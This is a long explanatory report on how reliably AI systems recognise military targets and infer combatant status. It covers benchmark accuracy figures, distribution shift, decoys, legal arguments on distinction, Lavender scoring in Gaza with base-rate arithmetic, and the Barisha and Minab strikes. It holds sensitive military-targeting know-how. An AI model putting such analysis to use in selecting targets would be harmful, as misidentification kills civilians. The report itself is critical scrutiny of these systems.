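Some of the best recent scores come from vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. Given an image and a list of names, such a model can pick the closest match without any training on the task. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research institute, collected about 50 public images of each of 18 military vehicle types, from Leopard 2 tanks to BRDM-2 scout cars, and tested several of these models. The best model correctly named 88.5% of the vehicle images without task training. A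 smaller model's accuracy rose from 55.6% to 93.3% after the team trained it on 16 images of each type.

These models did not have to find the vehicles in a wide landscape, and every correct answer was on the list of 18. The test therefore could not measure how often they would mistake a farm truck for a military vehicle.

Finding objects from the air is much harder, especially when the software hasn't been trained on similar images. TNO and its European partners tested this by running eight families of detectors on 3,316 frames of new footage from military and testing sites in France and Norway (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026, *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*). The footage included snow, rain and trees, and only project members had access to it, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it.

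The best average precision was 29.3%, with a required box overlap of 50%. Training on civilian drone images from Chinese cities raised the best score on aerial footage from 18.7% to 27.1%, but made the detectors worse on ground footage. For small objects seen from the air, no detector exceeded 10% on the stricter overlap measure. Objects counted as small if they covered less than 32 by 32 pixels, which would include the 23-by-12-pixel tank. People who appeared large in the image were much easier to detect, with every detector scoring at least 58% before the extra training.

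These scores probably understate what a military could achieve with its own data. None of the detectors was trained on military footage from the project, and some lost marks because their boxes left out a tank's gun barrel. But the task was easier than real targeting in one respect, because Liezenga and colleagues merged tanks, cars and vans into a single "vehicle" class, so a detector could score full marks without distinguishing a tank from a car.

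Aerial recognition can work well for civilian traffic on open roads, where drivers do not usually try to hide from the camera. In *UAV-Based Intelligent Traffic Surveillance System* (2025), software detected 90.8% of vehicles in drone footage of such traffic from 200 metres up and classified 90.3% by type. It missed 7.5% of vehicles, typically because of occlusion, lighting or low contrast.

*SAMChat* (2025) tested whether vision-language models could spot secluded military sites in aerial images. A small open model found about 97 of 203 sites, while GPT-4 and a Claude model of the time each found at most 68. Further training doubled recall. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4 and that Claude model, so those scores are out of date. Vegetation can still conceal a missile site, and industrial plants and circular fields can still resemble one.

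Other tests show more confusion between lookalikes. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025), vision-language models produced many false positives when locating cars in aerial images. In one scene from *UAV-DETR* (2026), most of the detectors mistook a bird for a drone.

The vehicle tests do not measure how often software labels a civilian vehicle as military, the error that matters most for distinction. The TNO naming test used only military vehicles, and the European detection test merged military and civilian ones. Liu and colleagues came closest, with a radar test of 40 civilian and 10 mainly military types. The best accuracy was 85.2%, but this score also counts mistaking one civilian model for another as an error. The military images came from an American dataset of the 1990s and the civilian ones from a recent Chinese dataset,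 so software might have told the groups apart partly by how the images were made.

Researchers also staged or selected most of the images, and none of these tests set out to measure performance on decoys, burnt-out vehicles or ruined streets. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) say in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* that an existing set of military drone images leaves out many real-world situations.

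### When conditions differ from training

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it processes in use. The Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point warns that machine-learning algorithms reliably identify patterns only where conditions match their training. Liu and colleagues measured how much various changes affect classification by comparing ten methods on radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types. The table shows the best score for each kind of change.

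| Difference between training and test images | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random split of the same collection) | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radio waves) | 84.6% |
| Depression angle (how steeply the radar looks down) | 43.1% |
| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
| Direction from which the radar views the vehicle | 29.0% |

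The tests in which training and test images differed also used fewer training images, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy. It probably does not explain most of the drop, because accuracy stayed above 80% when only the band or polarisation changed, and those tests also had small training sets. Shaya later varied the depression angle while keeping the number of training images fixed. Accuracy was 83–89% at the angle used in training, averaged 57% at angles 15 degrees away and fell to 26% at 45 degrees.

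Shaya also found one reason why recognition gets worse in new scenes. He blacked out the vehicle in every radar image, trained a network on what was left and tested it on images blacked out in the same way. On MSTAR, the American dataset from the 1990s, the network still picked the right vehicle out of ten 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On Liu and colleagues' dataset, it scored 63.3%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The ground around each vehicle was often enough to identify it because the training and test images came from the same places.

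Those background clues become misleading in new scenes. A network trained on whole images scored 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes but 22.8% in new scenes. When Shaya let it use only the vehicle, accuracy in new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the background had been lowering accuracy, but removing it recovered only a small part of the loss. A larger model already trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more.

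In another experiment, Shaya trained a network on images of most vehicles at the test angle but left out that angle for a few. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when the network had no images of any vehicle at the test angle. The network mostly labelled them as vehicles it had more training data on. If a military collects thorough data on enemy vehicles and sparse data on local vans and tractors, the same effect could make its software label civilian vehicles as military ones.

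Weather can be just as disruptive. In one of van Woerden and colleagues' tests, a model's score fell from 84% on clear images to 43.1% when simulated snow covered 30% of the picture. The pattern of the cover also mattered. With about 80% of the image hidden, another model lost 21.6 percentage points when the cover was broad vertical bars, but 60.2 points when it looked like rain, because fine streaks break up every part of the vehicle while broad bars leave some parts whole. Larger models and better training reduced the losses but did not eliminate them.

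Real use can also expose a problem that developers missed. Livingstone reports that in 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was correct about 25% of the time in real conditions. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. Better data can fix such a failure, but only after somebody notices it and collects images from the right place.

### Camouflage, decoys and disguise

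An enemy who knows that software is searching for tanks can change what tanks look like, so tests from before a war may overstate how well recognition will work during it. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* lists electronic jamming and adversarial perturbations among the threats to radar recognition. An adversarial perturbation is a small change designed to make software give the wrong label, and a person looking at the same image may not notice it.

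Simpler tricks fool people as well as machines. A good inflatable tank has the outline of a real one, so a system that labels it "tank" has matched the shape correctly but misidentified the object. Adding a thermal sensor may help, since a decoy may lack a warm engine. Attacking a decoy could kill people living nearby for little or no military gain, even though it is not in itself an attack on civilians.

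Civilians are in more danger when fighters disguise military transport as civilian. If fighters carry rockets in ordinary lorries, software that flags only obvious military vehicles will miss them. Lowering the software's threshold for flagging a vehicle might catch some, but it would also flag more lorries that carry furniture or food. Better recognition can help only if the sensor detects a difference between the two kinds of lorry. Otherwise, the attacker needs other information about the lorry.

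### Automatic recognition in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, recognition software has to detect enemies who hide from drones every day. Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds and uses semi-autonomous drones. He told Livingstone in March 2026 that automatic targeting could capture "less than half of the targets" because they were all camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives, where targets are out in the open.

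Matviyuk's estimate sounds closer to recall than to precision. It suggests that the software misses many real targets, but doesn't show how often it picks the wrong object. The estimate also comes from one developer's experience, not a published test. His company and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Livingstone's publication leave the final decision to strike to a human operator, partly to protect civilians.

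Hit rates do not measure how accurately targets were identified. Suppose operators launch 100 drones and 70 hit the vehicles the operators chose, a hit rate of 70%. If 14 of those 70 vehicles turn out to be civilian, only 80% of the hits were on correctly identified targets. Guidance software that keeps a drone locked on to a moving vehicle could raise the hit rate to 90% without changing the share of civilian vehicles among those hit. The drones would then hit 18 civilian vehicles instead of 14. A company that advertises a high hit rate may have improved steering but not identification.

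The number of targets that software helps to find does not measure its accuracy. Kraus reports that from 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass possible targets to Ukrainian forces, sharing 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. Kraus describes this as Maven's breakthrough, and the Ukrainians evidently found the information useful enough to use in strikes. But to calculate precision, someone would have to check what was at each location.

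### Comparing machines with people

Machines may already match or beat people at naming military equipment. The machine's 93.3% in the TNO test is higher than the analysts' 84% in the Pentagon data. Machines can also watch many places at once, while *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* notes that people monitoring several video streams can miss enemy activity. A member of the Maven team told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". Kraus reports that during one US raid, a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had noticed.

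The evidence against that claim is stronger for difficult conditions. The TNO test and the Pentagon data used different images and tasks, and no people took the TNO test. When the Pentagon compared software with analysts, the analysts made far fewer errors. Software has also lost more than half its accuracy when researchers changed the scene or the viewing angle. People might struggle with unfamiliar radar images too, but neither Liu and colleagues nor Shaya tested people on them.

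On clear images of vehicles from a known list, current software probably does as well as most people, and it works far faster. Maven's 60% figure is probably out of date, and none of the tests above used the strongest general models of late 2026, which may cope better with new scenes. To find out whether these models beat trained analysts, researchers would need to give both the same images of camouflaged and civilian vehicles in places that neither had studied.

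A correct detection can still lead to a disputed strike. In October 2019, US forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Shabibi reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians.

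## How civilian or combatant status is inferred

A camera system may correctly label a man, a rifle and a pickup truck without establishing whether it is lawful to attack him. He could be a soldier, a farmer guarding sheep or a fighter who has just surrendered. His legal status depends on which group he belongs to, what he is doing and whether he can still fight, and sensors record some of these much better than others.

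### Visible cues and what they leave out

Combatant status is easiest to infer for uniformed soldiers. Combat dress, insignia and openly carried weapons are visible, and an attacker may lawfully fire on a soldier who is cooking or asleep, so the soldier's intentions hardly matter. However, medics and chaplains also wear uniform, but the law protects them, and a medic's armband may fill less than one pixel of an image. Vehicles can also mislead. Nathan G. Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) notes that Russia and Ukraine have both used civilian vehicles for supplies, medical evacuation and assaults because they were short of military ones.

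Fighters without uniforms may still carry visible weapons or radios, fire from a position or travel with known fighters. Protocol I requires those who cannot otherwise distinguish themselves to carry their arms openly during an engagement and while visible to the enemy beforehand. But in many civil wars civilians carry guns for protection, so a rifle is weak evidence. The attacker has to infer membership of an armed group, and perhaps the person's role in it, because a camera shows neither. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, members lose civilian protection only if their continuous function is to fight, so a group's accountant would keep it. The United States treats membership itself as enough to lose that protection.

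Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose protection through their conduct. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, set out the three conditions in the ICRC guidance, all of which an act must meet:

- It is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects.
- It causes that harm directly, either in one causal step or as an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation.
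- Its specific purpose is to support one party to the conflict against another.

Planting a roadside bomb counts as direct participation in hostilities, but assembling or smuggling its parts does not. A lookout in an ambush participates directly even if the ambush would have worked without one, whereas someone who makes weapons does not, even if the weapons are indispensable. On video, the lookout appears only as a person on a roof with a phone. To classify that person correctly, an attacker has to know that an ambush is under way, that the calls concern it and that the person is still helping.

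The law protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender, so attackers can look for signals of that intention. Soldiers may lay down their weapons and raise their hands, wave a white flag or call out. Aircraft can waggle their wings, and ships can lower their flags. The attacker still has to judge whether the person has really stopped fighting, and the signal has to reach a sensor that can record it. A camera without a microphone cannot pick up a shout, and a white cloth may barely show in a thermal image. *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) describes the recognition of surrender by autonomous weapons as a profound and little-studied problem.

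A soldier's visible injuries may not show whether the soldier is still a lawful target. Blood, a missing limb or a motionless body may suggest that someone is out of the fight, but the legal test is whether the wounds have left the person unable to defend themselves. A badly wounded soldier who keeps shooting remains a lawful target, while one who has lost consciousness from an invisible injury does not. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look closely before firing, but a pilot making repeated passes over it usually cannot, so the law requires less of the pilot.

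### Wood's argument from recognition and use

Wood, who studies the ethics and law of war at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that critics of autonomous weapons exaggerate how much inference the law demands. Most such weapons in use or development attack equipment, so distinction mostly means recognising an object, such as a tank, a missile or a radar transmitter. A weapon that searches for heavy vehicles by sound or vibration may also attack a bulldozer, but its users can predict that error and avoid using it where bulldozers are working.

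Wood extends the argument to people. Software can compare clothing with an enemy uniform and recognise raised hands and discarded weapons. Wood reports that some existing platforms recognise such signs of surrender. Since the law protects only a clearly expressed surrender, neither soldiers nor machines have to discover secret intentions.

Wood concedes that when nobody is fighting, neither people nor machines can practically tell fighters without uniforms from civilians. Wood proposes holding fire until someone visibly takes part, for instance by aiming a weapon at troops. A machine following this rule would treat a lookout on a roof as a civilian. It would fail to identify many lawful targets, but that does not violate the principle of distinction.

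That rule would work best for defending troops under fire. It would be much less useful for finding fighters at home or on the road, where much of the targeting in campaigns against armed groups takes place. Commanders would then have a reason to relax the rule and accept weaker cues.

Wood argues more broadly that distinction governs attacks, and therefore how weapons are used, rather than weapons in the abstract. Wood imagines a military headquarters in a city with five to ten civilian staff inside. The attacker can bomb the building and kill everyone, or send in an armed drone that recognises uniforms well but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The drone would probably kill three to five of the civilians. Wood argues that if the bombing would be lawful, using the drone would be too, and that the duty to minimise incidental harm may even require it.

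One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, whereas the drone picks the cleaner out and shoots. Wood replies that the commander attacks the headquarters in both cases, because a drone is not an agent and cannot itself carry out an attack in the legal sense. Wood adds that a bomb distinguishes between the people inside even less than the drone does.

This reply is persuasive for the headquarters because the building is a military objective. It is harder to apply to a drone patrolling a residential street for armed men. The street is not a military objective, so the commander's only targets are the people the drone selects. If the drone shoots someone holding a mop, the death may not be incidental to an attack on any military target.

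### Judgment and situational awareness

In *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction* (*International and Comparative Law Quarterly*), Winter (2020) accepted that machines might already be better than people at observation and recognition. But distinction also requires judgment based on awareness of the situation, and Winter found that machines were still far behind people in this respect. Winter concluded that using autonomous weapons built with the technology of the time would be unlawful.

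Winter and Wood agree more than their conclusions suggest. Wood cites Winter to support the claim that machines can recognise uniforms. Machines still lack some of the judgment needed, and the two differ on whether a person has to supply it during the attack or can do so beforehand, by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon. Judging beforehand is usually enough for an anti-missile gun on a ship in open water. It is much less reliable when a soldier may surrender or a family may drive into the area after launch. Winter's objection is stronger the longer a weapon searches and the more people it may encounter.

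In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), a paper for diplomats discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva, anthropologist of technology Lucy Suchman explains why the judgment might be hard to automate. An order never specifies every condition in which it applies, so soldiers have to interpret it in the situation they face. A machine's designers, however, must specify unambiguously the conditions for each action. The law offers no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into a recognition algorithm, because Protocol I mostly defines civilians by what they are not.

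Suchman also argues that simulated tests can show that a program does what its specification requires, but not that the specification suits the conditions the program will face, especially when opponents work hard to defeat assumptions about how they will behave. Suchman excludes defensive weapons that respond to unambiguous signals from uncrewed devices, so the argument does not apply to the naval gun.

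Machine learning has weakened one step in this argument, because developers no longer have to write a rule for every case and current models can interpret an unfamiliar scene from images and text. But someone still has to decide which training examples to label as combatants, and a vague or mistaken definition enters the system through those labels. A model also cannot interpret facts it does not have, and in war the missing facts are often about ordinary life.

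### The van at Barisha

The 2019 strike near al-Baghdadi's compound is a test of these arguments because detection seems to have worked. Shabibi cites Manson's history of Project Maven for the account that Maven detected the van. The fullest record of what followed is a redacted Pentagon assessment that NPR obtained through a lawsuit. According to NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties in Baghdadi raid* (2023), the assessment records that troops watched the van. The article does not mention Maven.

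At the start of the operation, US forces fired two volleys near the village the van would pass through, to warn civilians to stay indoors. Barakat, the survivor, said he and his friends saw no such warning. At 11:26 p.m., troops saw the van approach a junction where they had fought combatants moments earlier. It turned towards the compound, and the troops watched it travel 165 metres but did not try to turn it away. At 11:27, an aircraft fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of it. At 15 miles an hour on an unlit road, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react. The van kept moving, and the aircraft struck it.

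The military concluded that the men were hostile partly because they had not stopped. Later evidence did little to support that conclusion:

- A pilot took explosions after the strike as a sign of weapons on board, but the assessment could not establish what had exploded. NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) reported that the military had found no weapons.
- A US defence official initially said the van had fired on helicopters. In a 2020 email, another official said there had been no shooting from it.
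- An analyst recommended a top-secret annex setting out any intelligence that the men were combatants. Central Command found no record that anyone had produced it.
- The Zomia Center, which represents Barakat, has receipts showing that he transported olives to a press in the days before the strike. The Pentagon apparently never contacted him for its assessment.

Larry Lewis told NPR that he would call the strike a misidentification. The Pentagon later reopened the case (NPR, 2024) but, according to Shabibi, never released the results. The public evidence suggests that the people hit were civilians, though the US military has not accepted that.

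If the men were labourers, the case fits Winter's division between recognition and judgment. Maven correctly found a vehicle, but people then misjudged what its movement meant. The troops knew a lot about the battle and apparently nothing about the olive press or the shortest way home from it. Suchman considers a human capacity for situational awareness essential, but it did not give the troops those facts in the minute or so they had.

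Wood's cautious rule might have protected the men, since nobody had seen them with weapons before the strike. An autonomous weapon that fired only at people aiming weapons would probably not have fired on the van. One programmed to treat any vehicle that ignored warning shots as hostile would have repeated the troops' mistake. The Barisha case therefore illustrates the danger of treating movement towards troops as proof of hostility, but offers little evidence on whether machines or people judge status better.

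The strike also illustrates a drawback of better detection. If Maven drew attention to a van that people would otherwise have missed, they had to make another decision about status, and Maven did not supply the information they needed to make it well.

### Lavender and scores from personal data

Militaries also infer status from records of people's calls, movements and contacts. In US "signature strikes", analysts used patterns of behaviour to select targets whose names they might not know. Suchman criticises the practice for replacing systematic intelligence gathering with stereotyping.

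The best-known system for scoring people in this way is Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. According to Abraham, Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It was trained to recognize the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

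Abraham found examples of characteristics that could raise a person's score as a suspected militant in a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. They included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. People may do any of these for innocent reasons, particularly in a war that forces them from their homes. Phones also change hands, so one person's score may be applied to a relative or stranger who now has the phone.

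Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. Abraham reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff had checked several hundred of the flagged names and judged about 90% of them correct. The army then approved the list for wide use, with only a brief human check of each name.

The 10% error figure is therefore a share of the people Lavender flagged, not of all the civilians it examined. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been wrongly flagged. Even that may understate the legal error, because the staff were checking for links to Hamas, which also governed Gaza and employed police and civil servants. A link to Hamas does not establish that someone fights for it. One officer told Abraham that the training data had included civil defence workers. Others said the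 system sometimes flagged police officers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name or nickname.

The number of people flagged also changed with the threshold, and a check at one threshold cannot establish the error rate at a lower one.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people forces could attack. Abraham contrasted this denial with an early 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, known publicly as Colonel Yoav. Yoav described software that found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants, and said it had helped identify Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. The lecture makes the general denial hard to accept, but it does not establish how forces used Lavender's scores after October 2023.

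In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database of 47,653 named people whom intelligence officials considered active in the two groups' military wings. By May 2025, it listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, equal to about 17% of the roughly 53,000 deaths Gaza's health ministry had counted by then. The Israeli military disputed the figures. These figures do not measure Lavender's error rate, since some fighters were not in the database and many civilians died in strikes aimed at someone else. According to Airwars, Israel has never officially acknowledged killing civilians in strikes that used AI to identify targets.

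### How base rates change the result

It matters whether an error rate is a share of flagged people or a share of civilians, because lawful targets are common in some places and rare in others. Suppose a system flags 90 of every 100 combatants (90% sensitivity, or recall) and 10 of every 100 civilians (a 10% false positive rate). The chance that a flagged person is a combatant then depends on the base rate, the share of combatants among everyone examined.

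With a base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*, the share of flagged people who are combatants is:

*s* × *b* ÷ (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The top of the fraction counts the combatants flagged, and the bottom adds the civilians flagged. For 10,000 people, the results are:

| Base rate | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Combatants among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
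| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 2% | 180 | 980 | 16% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |

The software has the same error rates in every row. When half the people are combatants, nine in ten flags are correct. When only one person in a hundred is a combatant, the software flags 11 civilians for every combatant because there are far more civilians to misidentify. A developer who tests the system on equal numbers of combatants and civilians could truthfully report that 90% of its flags were correct, but a commander who expected the same in a city with few combatants would find that far fewer were.

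Lavender's reported figures imply a much lower false positive rate than the 10% in this example. Flagging 3,700 civilians out of nearly 2.3 million would be a rate of about 0.16%. At 10%, it would have flagged well over 200,000. Based on the Israeli database, the base rate in Gaza is about 2%, so a system needed a very low false positive rate for 90% of its flags to be correct, and a small increase in that rate would have caused it to flag thousands more civilians.

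The example system's flags are more reliable along a front between uniformed armies. If 95% of the people in a trench system are enemy soldiers, more than 99% of its flags are correct, and uniforms should also make its errors rarer. But when few soldiers are surrendering, most surrender alerts may be false. Suppose one soldier in a hundred is surrendering, and software detects surrender with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate. Only about 8% of its surrender alerts will be genuine. Operators who see mostly false alerts may start to ignore them or raise the threshold, and then miss people who have given up. Overall accuracy would not reveal these misses, because a weapon that never recognised surrender could still classify 99% of these soldiers correctly.

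In cities, fighters are usually a small minority and often dress like everyone else, so the base rate is lower and the cues are less reliable. At a base rate of 1%, requiring a second test to flag the same person raises the share of flagged people who are combatants from 8% to 45%, if the second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are unrelated. However, the two tests together find only 81% of combatants. The gain disappears if both tests make the same mistakes, for example because they rely on the same phone records.

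Attackers can also raise the base rate by examining fewer people, such as only those leaving a building from which someone has just fired rockets. This works if they have identified the right building and few civilians are sheltering in it. At Barisha, the troops may have assumed that anyone driving towards a raid at night was probably hostile, but people who lived nearby and did not know about the raid also used that road to get home.

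## How outdated records become targets

The troops at Barisha had about a minute to judge a moving van. People planning a strike on a building often have weeks, but most planned strikes start from a database entry that somebody else wrote, sometimes many years earlier. Correctly identifying the target depends on whether anyone has checked that the entry still matches the building.

### The life of a target entry

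The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence service, maintains the database US planners use. According to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, every location in it has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and one agency is responsible for keeping the information under that number current. If an analyst classifies a walled compound as a naval base, its entry keeps that label until someone changes it.

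Analysts are supposed to revalidate entries periodically by checking that the site is still what the label describes. When commanders want to attack a site, staff nominate it, legal advisers review the nomination and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. Sensitive targets can require approval at a higher level. Officers also turn the entry into exact coordinates for a weapon. The New York Times (2026) reported that if the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers should update it with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. An optional step called target vetting checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

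Many people work on a target before a strike, but most of them start from the same label. A lawyer who reads "naval facility" can confirm that naval facilities are lawful targets without learning that this one has closed. Just Security notes that a legal review based on an outdated DIA classification would not have exposed the error behind the Minab school strike.

Outdated records were a problem before AI targeting. In 1999, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly concluded that a building in Belgrade was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, but the building was the Chinese embassy, and the strike killed three people. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that year that database maintenance had suffered because the agency had too few staff for its workload.

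### How old the information may be

A 2015 US military instruction requires imagery to be no more than 90 days old when it is used for collateral damage analysis, the estimate of civilian harm before a strike. The limit can be extended to 180 days. According to a footnote, this sets no standard for how often anyone must refresh the databases.

The footnote leaves a large gap because collateral damage analysis concerns harm around a target that somebody has already judged to be military. An analyst can count the houses next door in a two-month-old picture and still rely on a ten-year-old record to classify the target itself.

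The reported rule for the entries themselves is much looser. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite a former DIA analyst who told a Sky documentary that internal rules required analysts to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. He said analysts had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran, and updated even these less often than required. According to him, analysts routinely warned their superiors, who considered the level of maintenance acceptable. This is one person's testimony, but other evidence also points to long neglect. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

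The DIA's Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its more automated replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

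### The strike on the school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, US missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guard Corps' navy, and its site had once been part of the Corps' base.

Satellite images show the conversion. One from 2013 shows the school building and the base on the same grounds. The Washington Post found that a wall had separated the two since 2015, and that builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. The New York Times dates the separation to between 2013 and 2016, and adds that the watchtowers near the building disappeared, while a painted sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. A 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That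 Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation published that September. CNN reported in July 2026 that an image from December 2025 appears to show many people playing in the yard. The school's exact opening date is unclear.

Information about the school was also easy to find on the ground and online. A Reuters investigation found that the school had a website and had been online for years (*Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, The Business Standard).

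When the war began that morning, staff closed the school and called parents to collect their children. Many parents said they had half an hour or less before the missiles hit. After the first explosion, teachers moved a group of pupils into the prayer room, and a second missile hit that area.

The most thoroughly documented death toll comes from Airwars (2026), which identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. In April, Minab's prosecutor announced a total of 156, including a six-month-old fetus, down from an earlier 168. Just Security gives at least 165. The New York Times reported at least 175 in March, citing Iranian officials, and the Washington Post attributed the same figure to Iranian state media. Zachary Cohen of CNN cites state media for 168 children and 14 adults, 182 in all, but someone may have mistaken the earlier total of 168 for the number of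 children.

Accounts also differ on the number of missiles. Airwars counts at least two hits on the school, and Erfan gives two. Just Security and a spokesman for Iran's education ministry say three, while AP (2026) reports only "at least one" US missile. Reuters found signs of at least seven explosions, but that figure covers the whole compound.

### How the correction got lost

An American analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. According to The Decoder, the tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry in the database. Kaine (2026), a US senator, went further, writing to the defence secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". If so, the reviews made the entry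 look more reliable without adding evidence that it was right.

The DIA still had the building coded as military when it passed its data to US Central Command, which ran the war. Officers there used that data to create the strike coordinates. Accounts of the exact label differ. One person told the Washington Post that the entry listed a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the area. In March, investigators did not yet know whether the DIA had held newer information. Iran's navy had not been a priority for the agency, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

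The 2019 note was one of at least two missed opportunities. In July, CNN reported that both MIDB and MARS had shown that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, gives CNN's explanation. Staff were under pressure to supply targets quickly, so they first updated the mobile ones that most directly threatened US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many fixed, lower-priority sites still had old entries when the war began. Two sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* say that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

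The two failures call for different remedies. Connecting the analyst's tool to the database would have shown planners that this particular building had changed. People did receive the database warnings, but these were about old intelligence in general, and nothing published so far indicates that they mentioned a school.

The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to look for civilians. From 2022 it built up a programme to reduce civilian harm and hired about 166 people for it, according to Crootof. The programme called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, Allam (2026) reported in ProPublica's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. Erfan, citing the Bloomberg investigation, writes that the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people.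 Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one.

No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. It is hard to know whether a full team would have caught the error. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so ten people would have had about 100 each to review. But they could have started well before the war, and a school beside a naval base is the kind of site such a team would look for.

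### What investigators have disclosed

Within a week, the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment indicated that the United States had hit the school. A third stage, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official told him that a separate independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage. The officer leading the inquiry submitted a report to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon has not released it. Most of what is public about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials.

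Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, conceded in May that the inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. It reached a similar finding about a strike on a sports facility, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Human Rights Watch had argued in March, in *Iran* (2026), that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

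### What Maven did and did not do

The Washington Post reported that, as US forces planned the campaign, the Maven Smart System suggested targets, ranked them by importance and issued precise coordinates. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that Maven helped choose weapons. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ran inside the system. According to the New York Times, Claude did not create targets directly but helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

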